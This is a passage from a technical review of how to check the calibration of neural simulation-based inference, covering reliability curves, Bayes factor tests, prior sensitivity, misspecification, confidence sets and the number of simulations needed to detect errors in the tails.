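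Kucharský and colleagues therefore recommend NPE with self-consistency training where possible, and NPLE otherwise. The case against classifiers is weaker than these results suggest, for two reasons. First, the classifier in the study of two groups trained for 1,600 steps. Elsemüller, Schnuerch and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, trained classifiers for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and these matched bridge sampling on simulated data. Second, NPE had access to the likelihood, and a scientist who has the likelihood could use bridge sampling instead, though more slowly. Methods that use the parameter posterior have a clearer advantage over classifiers on data that none of the theories describes well.

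*Extending evidence accumulation models to bounded continuous self-report data* (Wu, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) compared two models of how people rate their feelings on a continuous scale, using data from 215 people. Neither model has a usable likelihood, so there was no exact answer to compare with the network's.

### Reliability curves

To draw a *reliability curve*, a tester sorts simulated cases into bins by the probability reported for a theory. For each bin, the curve plots the fraction of cases that the theory really produced against the average reported probability. Calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes the distance from it:

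ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) × | average reported probabilityᵢ − fraction trueᵢ |

where bin i contains nᵢ of the N cases.

Elsemüller and colleagues used 15 bins and 5,000 test datasets. The median ECE over 25 repetitions was 0.014 when they compared two models of grouped data and 0.009 when they compared two theories of recognition memory. A classifier that always output 50% would have an ECE of zero, so they also checked how often the network gave the right model the higher probability, which was 89% of the time in the first comparison.

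These errors are about as small as the test can measure. Even exact probabilities have an ECE above zero, since the observed fraction in each bin varies by chance. If 5,000 cases were spread evenly over 15 bins, exact probabilities would have an ECE of about 0.017 on average. This average is lower when most probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Jeffrey and Wandelt call the same procedure *blind coverage testing* because it needs only the labels of the simulated datasets, not their true Bayes factors. They convert each Bayes factor K to a probability K/(1 + K) and give each bin an error bar of √(p(1 − p)/n). In their example with 100 parameters, the scatter around the diagonal matched these error bars.

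Later studies have added other checks. *Robust statistical significance for Gravitational Wave inference* (2026) also compares five separately trained networks with one another, and compares 200 of their Bayes factors with values from a standard package that takes ten minutes to compute each one. *Microlensing Detection and Inference via Learned Bayes Factors* (2026) uses a toy problem with known Bayes factors to test whether a network loses information. The network scored a random signal above a random noise example with probability 0.725, compared with 0.726 for the exact Bayes factors, and its reliability curve lay on the diagonal. Most applications have no exact Bayes factors to compare against, and *ENFR* (2026) notes that only the calibration of the Bayes factors can be assessed when the likelihood is unknown.

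A well-calibrated network can still make noticeable errors in individual probabilities. *SelectPFN* (2026) describes a network that estimates the probability that each variable belongs in a regression model. Its expected calibration error over 10,000 simulated tasks was 0.0005. On other tasks, where the exact probabilities could be computed, even a larger version of the network was off by 0.028 on average.

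### Why the average probability is a weak check

An older check compares only a theory's prior probability and its average posterior probability over many simulated datasets, which are equal if the posterior probabilities are exact. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021) introduced this check for Bayes factors in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, calling it simulation-based calibration. It is the same comparison of averaged posterior with prior that the estimator with the reversed sign passed earlier.

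A coin toss illustrates how little a calibration check can detect. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 under theory A and 0.6 under theory B, the theories are equally likely before the toss, and the coin is tossed once. The exact probability of B is 0.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails, and each result occurs half the time.

| Reported probability of B after heads, tails | Average | ECE | Information gain (nats) |
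|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 (exact) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (overconfident) | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.085 |
| 0.4, 0.6 (theories swapped) | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.061 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (toss ignored) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.69, 0.50 (Bayes factor 1.5 times too high) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The overconfident scorer passes the average check no matter how many cases the tester simulates. It fails the reliability curve check because B produced only 60% of the datasets for which the scorer assigns B a probability of 80%. With 100 simulated tosses, about 50 fall in the 80% bin, and the gap of 20 percentage points is about three and a half standard errors. The average check detects only the last error in the table, which consistently favours one theory.

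Modrák, Stroppel and Bürkner (2025) prove in *Simulation-based validation of Bayes factor computation* that, for two theories, having a perfect reliability curve is equivalent to passing a rank test on the theory's label. In practice, the reliability curve usually needs somewhat fewer simulations, probably because the rank test has to break ties at random. Any scorer that passes either test also passes the average check in the long run, so the average check is useful mainly because it is fast.

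They also compared the checks on two theories about counts, with 25 observations per dataset:

- When they added random noise to the log Bayes factor, typically changing the Bayes factor about sevenfold in either direction, the reliability curve revealed it fairly quickly but the average check generally did not.
- When they made every Bayes factor about seven times too large, all the checks found the error, and the average check needed the fewest simulations.
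- When the calculation ignored half of the observations, both the reliability curve and the average check passed. Ranking the likelihood of the full data revealed the problem, but only after several hundred simulations.

Another shortcut is to apply the average-ratio check described earlier to Bayes factors. If B is true, the Bayes factor in favour of A should average 1. The check is just as noisy here. Modrák and colleagues calculate that even for two normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart, it needs over 5,000 simulations to bring the standard error below 0.1.

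### Tests of standard software

In *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?*, Schad and Modrák (2024) applied the average check and reliability curves to bridge sampling for three common experimental designs in psychology. The software warned that its estimate might be unusually variable in 20%, 3% and 37% of the simulations. The Bayes factors were generally accurate when there was no warning but unreliable when there was one. Quadrupling the number of Markov chain draws hardly reduced the number of warnings.

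In simulations with warnings, the average posterior probability of the theory that an effect exists was too high when its prior probability was 20% and tended to be too low when its prior was 80%. Schad and Modrák conclude that noise was pushing the average towards 50%. The average check would therefore miss this fault if both theories started at 50%, which is the usual choice. The first design used these equal priors, and in its simulations with warnings the average check showed no clear sign of bias, but the reliability curves deviated from the diagonal.

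Simulations with warnings can validly be tested separately, because a warning depends only on the data. Exact probabilities remain calibrated within any group that the tester defines from the data alone, but not within groups defined by the correct answer. In the coin example, the exact probability of B averages only 52% over datasets that B produced.

Splitting the cases can also reveal errors that cancel in the overall reliability curve. Modrák and colleagues tested a package's Bayesian t-test on samples of five measurements, but their simulations fixed the true standard deviation at 1, while the package assumed it was unknown. The overall curve looked good, but the package gave too little probability to an effect when the sample standard deviation was high and too much when it was low. The mismatch caused these errors, and once the simulations matched the package's assumptions, the package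 passed every check in 50,000 cases. Modrák and colleagues say that such mismatches were by far the most common cause of apparent miscalibration in their work, so the simulation code is the first thing to check after a failed test.

### Errors that a reliability curve can hide

Binning hides errors among very confident probabilities. With 15 bins, the top bin runs from 0.933 to 1. If a scorer reports 0.9999 when the exact probability is 0.99, its odds are about a hundred times too high, but the probability is off by less than 0.01. Elsemüller and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind when they compared their classifier with bridge sampling. The two agreed well up to a Bayes factor of about 13,000. Above that, the classifier's values levelled off while those from bridge sampling kept rising, and the reliability curve showed no sign of the problem. Finer bins would help only if each contained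 many more test cases.

Probabilities near 0 or 1 may also be too rare to test. In the comparison of N(0, 1) with N(0, 2), the exact probability of B exceeds 99% only when x is more than 4.4 from zero, which happens in about four of every 5,000 simulated datasets. If the real observation is x = 5, a reliability curve based on 5,000 cases provides almost no evidence about the probability the scientist will report. Posterior SBC can concentrate the simulations near the real data. For a model comparison, Modrák and colleagues also adjust the prior over theories so that both remain common in the test.

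Checking probabilities over three or more theories requires a separate reliability curve for each theory against all the others. Testing the theories in pairs is not enough, because combining the pairwise results can introduce errors. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) warns that averaging learned Bayes factors overstates the evidence for the leading model. For example, suppose three theories have exact probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and each is scored by its average log Bayes factor against the other two. This multiplies the log odds between any two theories by 1.5, so the leading theory gets 72% even though every pairwise Bayes factor was exact.

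### Each theory's prior over its own parameters

A Bayes factor compares theories together with their priors over parameters. Suppose 100 measurements, each with standard deviation 1, average 0.3. Theory A again has θ = 0, and theory B gives θ a normal prior centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of B's prior | Posterior for θ under B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.297 ± 0.100 | 90% |
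| 10 | 0.300 ± 0.100 | 47% |

The data determine θ almost completely, so the choice of prior hardly affects the parameter estimate. But that choice does affect whether the scientist reports good evidence for an effect, because the wider prior puts most of its probability on large effects that the data rule out, which lowers B's evidence.

A reliability curve can't show which prior is right. In the test cases, θ is drawn from whichever prior the scientist chose, so exact probabilities pass the check under either prior. A calibrated 90% therefore means that B is right in 90% of such cases, provided that true effects vary as its prior assumes. Priors on parameters that the theories share can matter too, though they usually get little attention. Modrák and colleagues found clear miscalibration when the simulations and the analysis used different priors for a shared intercept or noise level.

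### When every listed theory is false

The probabilities of the listed theories add up to 100% whether or not any of them is true. In the coin example, suppose the real coin is fair, so both theories are wrong. Each head multiplies the odds of B by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, there is a 73% chance that one of the two theories has a probability above 99%, and each theory is equally likely to be the one favoured. This can happen even when the probabilities are calculated correctly. In simulations where one of the theories is true, a theory with an exact probability above 99% would be the true one more than 99% of the time.

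Elsemüller and colleagues saw this happen with the two theories of recognition memory. They generated 100 datasets of noise by using fair coin flips to set each item's type and the response to it. Bridge sampling gave one theory an average probability of 99.9965%, and their network gave it 99.9958%. They interpret the agreement as a tentative sign that the network stays accurate when no theory is true. The high probabilities also show that a well-calibrated network can assign near-certain probability to a theory that did not produce the data.

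A network may also compute the wrong probabilities for the listed theories. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a converged Markov chain returns the posterior implied by the model, however badly the model fits. An amortized network can return a different posterior when real data differ from its training simulations. Kucharský and colleagues, for example, obtained inaccurate Bayes factors for shifted data. In such cases, a strong preference for one theory may come from applying Bayes' rule to a poor list of theories, or from using a network outside its training range. Reliability curves cannot distinguish these causes, because every test case comes from a listed theory.

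Checking how well the favoured theory fits the data can reveal a bad list of theories. If the fair coin lands heads 506 times in 1,000 tosses, B has a probability above 99%, but B predicts about 600 heads with a standard deviation of 15. The result is six standard deviations too low for B and even further from A's prediction of 400. *ENFR* estimates each theory's evidence as well as the Bayes factors, and the evidence could help with such checks when the data are too complicated for a simple count.

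## What can be checked without a known prior or a correct simulator?

All the tests described so far draw true parameter values from a stated prior and data from a stated simulator, so a pass applies only when both are correct. Even posterior SBC, which starts from the real observation, depends on the prior through the posterior it samples. But scientists are often unsure of the prior, and nobody can assign one to theories that no one has thought of yet.

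### A calibrated estimator under a different prior

In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior for the prior N(0, 1) gives the 95% region x/2 ± 1.39. The table compares this region with the interval x ± 1.96, which uses no prior, when the measurement works as assumed but the true values of θ follow some other distribution.

| Distribution of the true θ | Coverage of x/2 ± 1.39 | Coverage of x ± 1.96 |
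|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (as assumed) | 95% | 95% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 99% | 95% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 78% | 95% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 62% | 95% |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 71% | 95% |

A rank test with cases drawn from N(0, 1) would never reveal the problem, because the estimator is exact for those cases.

Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, measured the same effect on simulated gamma rays, which astronomers detect through the showers of particles they cause in the atmosphere. They trained a network on showers with energies typical of the Crab Nebula. Its 90% regions contained the true energy and direction for 86% of showers from the Crab Nebula, 81% from the galaxy Markarian 421, and 73% from a hypothetical dark matter signal with more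 high-energy rays. The network was therefore slightly overconfident even on the source it was trained for. The physics of the showers was the same in all three cases, so the further drop comes from the change of source. In another of their studies, a network trained mostly on giant stars gave regions with almost no chance of containing the true properties of a star like the Sun.

### Confidence sets that need no prior

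The interval x ± 1.96 comes from the *Neyman construction*, which Jerzy Neyman formalized in 1937. For each candidate value θ₀, the scientist finds a range of data that θ₀ would produce 95% of the time, and keeps θ₀ if the real data fall within that range. The data fall within the true value's range 95% of the time, whatever that value is, so the resulting *confidence set* contains the true value 95% of the time. For x = 2, the set runs from 0.04 to 3.96.

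With a simulator, the obvious way to find these ranges is to run a large batch of simulations at every θ₀ on a fine grid, which becomes impractical with several parameters. Dalmasso, Masserano and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference*, avoid this by assuming that the ranges change smoothly with θ. Their method uses three separate sets of simulations:

1. With the first, they train a network to compute a *test statistic*, a number that measures how well a dataset fits a given θ₀.
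2. With the second, they fit a regression that predicts the cutoff for this statistic at each θ₀.
3. With the third, they record whether each confidence set contains the true value, and fit another regression to estimate coverage as a function of θ.

The third step also works for credible regions from any neural estimator. It can show for which true parameter values a posterior would fail, without assuming how likely those values are.

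Masserano, Dorigo and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-Based Inference with WALDO*, build the test statistic from an ordinary neural posterior by dividing the squared distance between θ₀ and the posterior mean by the posterior variance. The prior then affects the size of the confidence set but not its coverage, as a calculation for the Gaussian example shows.

| Observation | WALDO 95% set | x ± 1.96 |
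|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −1.64 to 1.64 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| x = 2 | 0.02 to 3.64 | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| x = 6 | 1.45 to 7.64 | 4.04 to 7.96 |

The WALDO set is narrower than x ± 1.96 when the observation agrees with the prior and much wider when it doesn't. In a test with two parameters, Masserano and colleagues found that the 95% credible regions from a normalizing flow had coverage as low as 0–10% for true values far from the centre of the prior. WALDO sets built from the same flow had about 95% coverage everywhere.

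Carzon and colleagues use the posterior density as the test statistic. They prove that if the true values follow the training prior, the resulting sets have the smallest average size of any sets that are valid at every θ. In the gamma-ray study, their sets had 90% coverage for all three sources.

These guarantees assume that the regression for the cutoff is accurate. *Conformal Calibration of Statistical Confidence Sets* (Cabezas, Soares and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds with a finite number of simulations. Its method, TRUST, divides the parameter space into cells with a regression tree and computes a conformal cutoff in each cell. LoCart does the same with the space of datasets. The finite-sample guarantee applies to the average over a cell, and coverage at each θ approaches 95% only as the number of simulations grows. In one test on an epidemic model with a single observation,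 a tuned version of the method had an average coverage error of 6.6 percentage points with 10,000 simulations and 6.1 with 30,000. On Two Moons, the error fell from 2.2 points to 1.7.

Confidence sets do not give the probability that θ is positive, so a scientist can't use them in a decision rule that weighs probabilities against losses. For a particular dataset, a confidence set can also contain no possible value of θ. This happens with the 95% interval x ± 1.96 if θ cannot exceed 1 and the observation is x = 4. The 95% is how often the procedure's intervals contain θ over many datasets, including those where the scientist can see that the interval has missed. Constructing confidence sets doesn't require a prior, but it does require a correct simulator or real cases with known parameters.

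### Comparing the answers under many priors

A scientist who wants probabilities can instead report how much those probabilities depend on the prior. For x = 2 in the Gaussian example, the probability that θ is positive is 81% if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, 92% if it is 1, and 96% if it is 2. The probability exceeds a decision threshold of 80% under all three priors, but a threshold of 95% only under the widest.

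This *sensitivity analysis* used to require repeating the whole calculation for each prior. In *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023) train one network on simulations from many priors and simulators, with a description of the prior and simulator in use as an extra input. After training, the user can change the prior and get a new posterior almost immediately. For example, the user can raise the prior's density to a power. For a Gaussian prior, a power of 4 halves the standard deviation and a power of ¼ doubles it. In one study of human decision-making, Elsemüller and colleagues combined 8,100 variations of the prior and data with 20 separately trained networks, which gave 162,000 posteriors.

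As with the Bayes factors earlier, calibration can't determine which of these answers is right. The range of answers also depends on which priors the scientist includes. With a prior centred on −2, for example, the probability that θ is positive would be only 50%.

### Scoring predictions as outcomes arrive

Open-ended hypotheses have no list of priors to vary and no parameter space to search, but a tester can still compare a scorer's predictions of future events with the outcomes. A scorer that assigns probabilities to theories can make these predictions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

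This is closely related to the model comparison described earlier. If a theory M assigns a probability to each observation given the previous ones, their product is the theory's evidence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | M) = p(x₁ | M) × p(x₂ | x₁, M) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, M)

A theory's total log score on its predictions is therefore its log evidence, and the difference between two theories' totals is the log Bayes factor. Nobody has to list the competing theories in advance, because a new theory can be scored on what happens after it is proposed.

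Real outcomes can also reveal that every theory under consideration is wrong, as 506 heads in 1,000 tosses did in the earlier coin example.

#### Dawid's theorem

Could a scorer that follows the rules of probability be trusted to be calibrated without such a record? Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. *Coherent* here means that all the forecasts come from one joint probability distribution P over the whole sequence of outcomes, and that each forecast takes account of the outcomes so far. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Select events by any rule that uses only information available before the outcome, such as "all events with a forecast of 30%". If the rule selects infinitely many events, then

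average of (yᵢ − pᵢ) over the selected events → 0

with probability 1 according to P. The reason is that, under P, each difference yᵢ − pᵢ has an expected value of zero given everything that came before. Positive and negative differences therefore cancel in the long run, by a version of the law of large numbers.

The theorem requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, point out that a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated with this feedback, but not necessarily without it. Suppose a coherent scorer gives a theory a probability of 70%, and the theory makes 100 predictions that will all be right if it is true and all wrong if it is false. The scorer then gives each prediction 70%, but either all or none will come true. It can revise its forecasts after the first outcome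 if the outcomes arrive one at a time, but if they all arrive together, the 100 predictions provide only one test of its calibration. Predictions from a single scientific theory are often related in this way, so counting them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem's probability of 1 is the forecaster's own probability. A forecaster who is certain that each day in a desert has an independent 30% chance of rain is coherent and expects to be calibrated, but will be badly wrong. Dawid regarded this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence. A coherent forecaster gives zero probability to long-run miscalibration, and so has no coherent way to respond to a record that suggests it.

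#### Oakes's reply

One might hope for a forecasting method so flexible that it would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed that this is impossible for any method whose forecasts are fixed by the past outcomes. Given such a method, let the actual chance of rain depend on its forecast p as follows:

- if p is at most ½, the chance of rain is p + ½
- if p is greater than ½, the chance of rain is 1 − p

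When the method forecasts 30%, it rains on 80% of days, and when it forecasts 70%, it rains on 30%. The actual chance never equals the forecast, so the method is miscalibrated at every level it uses repeatedly.

The argument shows that every such method relies on some assumption about the world. It does not show that calibration is unlikely in practice, since weather does not respond to forecasts in this way. A forecaster who chooses partly at random can avoid the problem, because the outcomes then cannot depend on the exact number chosen. Some randomized methods are calibrated in the long run on any sequence, without any knowledge of the subject. Calibration on real outcomes is therefore no more a sign of knowledge than calibration on simulations, so the tester also needs a measure such as the log score.

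These results mean that, for a scorer of new theories, neither coherence nor a clever method can replace a record of real predictions. Such a record supports trust in future forecasts only as far as the future questions resemble the past ones. The outcomes must also have become known after the scorer's training ended, or the scorer may have memorized them. The record tests theories only through their predictions, so two theories that make the same predictions will always get the same score, however different their explanations.

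### Can a language model supply the prior?

Real outcomes can take years to arrive, so a tester might create test cases instead. A language model could write hypotheses, a programmer or another model could turn each one into a simulator, and the tester could check whether the scorer's probabilities match how often each hypothesis produced the data. The hypotheses would then come from a *synthetic prior*, the distribution of hypotheses that the language model tends to write.

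This is a legitimate reference distribution for testing a scorer's calculations. The proof behind the rank test requires the true values to come from the prior the scorer is meant to use, but that prior need not describe the world. A failure would therefore be evidence of an error, provided the scorer was meant to use this prior and the simulators match the hypotheses. A pass would show that the scorer's probabilities are right for hypotheses like those the language model writes, though such hypotheses may be true much more or less often in nature than in the test.

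For example, suppose half of the test cases come from the hypothesis that a drug works and half from the hypothesis that it does not. If the data favour the first hypothesis by a Bayes factor of 9, a calibrated scorer gives it a probability of 90%. But if only one in ten such drugs works, the correct probability is 50%.

Part of the test result still applies to the real cases. If a scorer is calibrated for two fixed theories at equal prior odds, multiplying its reported odds by the real prior odds gives calibrated odds, as long as the simulators are right. In the example, odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by prior odds of 1 to 9 give even odds. A synthetic prior would therefore be safer for testing how a scorer weighs evidence than for justifying its final probabilities.

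The closest research is on seismic and medical imaging, where the true image is rarely known. Researchers often train a prior for this work on an archive of images reconstructed by an older method. Some features of an image have no effect on the measurements, so the older method had to fill them in by assumption. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) proves that the new prior inherits these assumptions unchanged, however many real measurements went into the archive. If the assumed spread is half the true one and centred correctly, 95% intervals for these features contain the true value only 67% of the time. If the archive keeps only a single best image for each measurement, the ideal prior has no uncertainty about these features.

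No check based on the measurements and the archive can reveal the error, because different truths would produce exactly the same measurements. SBC can't either, because it draws its test cases from the same prior. A few real cases with known truth can help. With nine, for example, conformal prediction can give a 90% interval whatever the prior.

The same reasoning applies to written hypotheses. Under Bayes' rule, two theories that predict the same data keep the relative odds the prior gave them. A language model learns from texts whose authors preferred some such theories to others, and those preferences could pass into the synthetic prior and then into the scorer. If the scorer is built on the same language model, any bias they share would pass the test as correct. Such a prior would also favour hypotheses that people have already written about, so even a large test might contain few that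 resemble a genuinely new theory. The tester also has to decide which sentences mean the same thing, because the probability of a theory is the total over all the ways of wording it.

### When the simulator is wrong

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the simulator or prior and the process that produced the real data. The review *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, from appliedAI, separates errors in the simulator, the prior and the inference. Calibration tests usually address only inference errors, because they don't use real data.

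Some methods compare real and simulated data to detect a mismatch between them. The review describes one that trains a network to compress each dataset into a few numbers that follow a standard normal distribution for simulated data. If the numbers for the real data are far from that distribution, the simulator probably does not describe the data well. Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues suggest that it is also a sign of a mismatch when separately trained networks agree on simulated data but disagree on the real data.

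These methods can miss a mismatch and cannot always identify its cause. In the Gaussian example, suppose the instrument adds 2 to every reading. Real observations then follow N(2, 2) instead of N(0, 2), and the region x/2 ± 1.39 contains the truth 71% of the time. A single reading of 2 would look normal because it is 1.4 standard deviations from the simulated average. With 100 readings from different cases, the average would be about 2 with a standard error of 0.14, which clearly reveals a mismatch. But the readings would have the same distribution if the instrument were accurate and the true values were centred on 2. For x = 2, the posterior should be centred on 0 if the instrument is biased and on 2 if the true values are shifted. The original estimator centres it on 1, and the readings alone cannot determine whether to move the centre up or down.

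Self-consistency training, described earlier for comparing theories, can also be used to reduce the errors a network makes on unfamiliar data. It uses unlabelled observations, meaning those whose parameters are unknown. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2026) tested it on a normal model with ten parameters and 1,024 training simulations. For observations centred two or more prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the ordinary NPE posterior collapsed to almost zero width. With the extra training, the posterior stayed close to the exact one, even for observations much further away. As few as four unlabelled observations clearly improved the results.

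The likelihood was known in this experiment, and the gains were smaller when a network had to learn it. Mishra and colleagues also prove that, with a known likelihood, the added loss keeps the exact posterior under the stated prior and simulator as the target. The method can therefore help against network errors, but it can't correct a wrong model. For the instrument that adds 2, a perfectly self-consistent posterior for x = 2 would still be centred on 1 instead of 0.

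Correcting the model takes outside information. *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella et al., 2025) uses a small set of real observations with known parameters. In the Gaussian example, four such observations would probably be enough to tell whether the instrument or the prior is at fault. The average of x − θ would be about 2 if it were the instrument and about 0 if it were the prior, with a standard error of 0.5.

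Many fields have no real observations with known parameters, because nobody can measure the parameters. *MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses text recorded alongside the data, such as the instructions given in an experiment, to predict how the real data differ from the simulations. The main version of the method needs no known parameters, but it learns the correction from real observations paired with simulations run under matching conditions. It worked well when the text identified the kind of mismatch. But Wehenkel and colleagues' method did better on an epidemic model in which weekend cases were reported late, because observations with known parameters revealed the delay directly.

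## How many simulations reveal an error in the tails?

Even when the prior and the simulator are right, a coverage test needs many cases to reveal much about very high or very low probabilities. In 1,000 cases, a region that misses the truth 0.1% of the time is expected to miss once, and a region that misses three times as often is expected to miss only three times.

### The arithmetic of rare misses

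If the test cases are independent, the number of misses in n cases follows a binomial distribution. For a region with true coverage c, the standard error of the estimated coverage is

√( c(1 − c)/n )

With 1,000 simulated cases, the standard error of the measured coverage is 0.7 percentage points at the 95% level and 0.1 points at the 99.9% level. The second error is smaller, but it is as large as the miss rate itself, so the coverage estimate is less useful at that level.

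Finding no misses is weak evidence that a region's coverage is correct. If the region misses at rate p, the chance of no misses in n simulations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no misses in 1,000 simulations therefore excludes miss rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.2%, which is twice the stated miss rate for a 99.9% region.

Suppose a region with a stated level of 99.9% covers the true parameter value only 99.7% of the time. A one-sided 5% test rejects the estimator if a calibrated one would produce at least as many misses less than 5% of the time. With 1,000 cases, a calibrated estimator has three or more misses 8% of the time and four or more 2% of the time, so the test rejects at four or more. The faulty region has that many only 35% of the time. With 10,000 cases, the threshold is 16 misses, and the faulty region, which averages 30,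 reaches it 99.8% of the time.

In the Gaussian example, a posterior standard deviation 10% too small produces this fault. But with 1,000 cases, a test of the same estimator's 95% region, which covers only 92%, would detect the error about 96% of the time. A tester can therefore find a posterior that is too narrow everywhere without examining the tails. The extra cases matter when the error is mainly in the tails, which may happen when a network gets the centre right but the tail shape wrong, as seen in the study of primordial non-Gaussianity.

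Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at *five sigma*. Without the new effect, the probability of a result at least this extreme is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 3.5 million. A check with 3.5 million simulated experiments would detect a tripled false-alarm rate 35% of the time, and one with 35 million would almost always detect it. Ruling out rates above the stated one takes about 10 million experiments, even if none of them produces a false alarm. The estimator with a standard deviation 10% too small would make false five-sigma discoveries twelve times as common.

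### The test sets researchers use

Published calibration tests are often much smaller. The table applies the same arithmetic to a range of sizes.

| Test cases | Standard error at the 95% level | Miss rates excluded if there are no misses | Chance of detecting 99.7% coverage instead of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.3 points | above 3.3% | 3% |
| 200 | 1.5 points | above 1.5% | 12% |
| 500 | 1.0 points | above 0.6% | 19% |
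| 1,000 | 0.7 points | above 0.3% | 35% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | above 0.15% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 0.3 points | above 0.07% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | above 0.03% | 99.8% |

*Amortized Posteriors for Estimation of Material Constitutive Parameters from Multimodal Measurements* (Seyed Mahmoud, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) infers the stiffness and yield strength of an aluminium alloy by pressing a small ball into a thin sheet. The study ran 300 detailed simulations and held back 90 as test cases. A test with 90 cases has a more than 90% chance of detecting that a 95% region really covers only 85%, but only about a 55% chance if the region covers 90%. The study's calibration test generates its observations with a fast statistical approximation to the simulator, so it could have used more cases without further detailed simulations.

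*A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (Popovic, Grayling and colleagues, 2026) used 200 simulated datasets, with 4,000 posterior draws for each. Taking many draws locates the edge of each credible region more precisely, but there are still only 200 chances for the truth to fall outside. A test of this size can reveal large errors. When Popovic and colleagues applied their network to 200 datasets from a separate, established supernova simulator, one parameter had a bias of more than two standard deviations.

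*Cosmology in the Einstein Telescope era* plots coverage out to three sigma, or 99.73%, using 500 cases. At that level, a calibrated estimator would miss the true value 1.35 times on average, and would have no misses 26% of the time. The plot shows this uncertainty with Jeffreys intervals, which are Bayesian intervals for an unknown proportion. With no misses, a 95% Jeffreys interval for the miss rate would extend to 0.5%, nearly twice the 0.27% expected of a calibrated estimator.

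Some earlier examples used many more simulations. The galaxy-cluster study tested 60,000, enough to expect about 60 misses at the 99.9% level. But even the 100,000 cases in parts of the 2022 benchmark would be far too few to estimate a probability of one in a million.

### A true theory with a tiny probability

Tail errors can do the most harm when a scorer is used to compare theories. Suppose that, for some kind of dataset, the exact posterior gives theory A a probability of 99.9% and theory B 0.1%, but the scorer gives B only 0.0001%. At every level up to 99.9%, both credible sets contain only A, so their coverage is identical. Between 99.9% and 99.9999%, the exact set contains both theories and has 100% coverage, while the scorer's set still contains only A and has 99.9% coverage. On a reliability curve, the error shifts a point by only 0.001.

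If B is true, the difference matters much more. Suppose a later experiment favours B by a Bayes factor of 10,000. This raises B's probability to 91% if it started at 0.1%, but only to 1% if it started at one in a million. If the system discards every theory with a probability below one in 100,000 to save computing time, it will already have discarded B in the second case, and later data cannot restore it.

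The log score is more sensitive than coverage because it depends on ratios of probabilities. When B is true, the faulty scorer loses log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, compared with the exact posterior. B is true in only one of a thousand such datasets, and the faulty scorer does slightly better on the rest because it gives A a higher probability, so its average loss is 0.0059 nats. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that average is larger than the loss, at 0.0069 nats. There is also a 37% chance that B produced none of the datasets, in which case the faulty scorer gets a slightly better log score than the exact posterior. With 10,000 cases, the average loss is about 2.7 standard errors.

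More extreme scores make the estimate even less stable. A true theory with a reported probability of 10⁻³⁰ adds 69 nats to the total, and one with a reported probability of zero makes the average infinite.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that remains finite. If q is the true probability of an event and p is the estimate,

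loss = ∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε prevents an infinite loss at p = 0. The loss is *proper*, which means that the true value minimizes its expected value. The exponent α determines which errors give a larger loss. When α is above about 1.5, an underestimate gives a larger loss than an overestimate by the same factor.

For rare events, the ordinary log score behaves like this loss with α = 1, so it penalises underestimates only lightly. If the exact probability is one in a million, reporting one in a billion adds 0.000006 nats to the expected loss, while reporting one in a thousand adds 0.001. A higher α would suit a tester who worries about discarding true theories, but no choice of loss can compensate for a test set in which the rare theory is never true.

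### Getting more from each simulation

Importance sampling, described earlier for correcting posterior draws, can also make rare misses more common in a test. The tester draws cases from an altered distribution and weights each one by its original probability divided by its altered probability.

In the Gaussian example, the exact posterior's 99.9% region misses the true θ when θ and the measurement error are both large and have opposite signs. If the tester doubles the prior's standard deviation, misses become 37 times as common. After weighting, the estimated miss rate is as precise as one from about three times as many ordinary cases. If the tester also doubles the standard deviation of the measurement error, the estimate is as precise as one from more than thirty times as many.

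A tester can alter the prior for any simulator, but altering the noise requires knowing the probabilities of the random events inside a run. If a run has thousands of these events, the weights can become very uneven. The altered distribution must also cover every way the estimator can fail. If it almost never produces one kind of failure, the estimated miss rate will usually be too low, with no warning.

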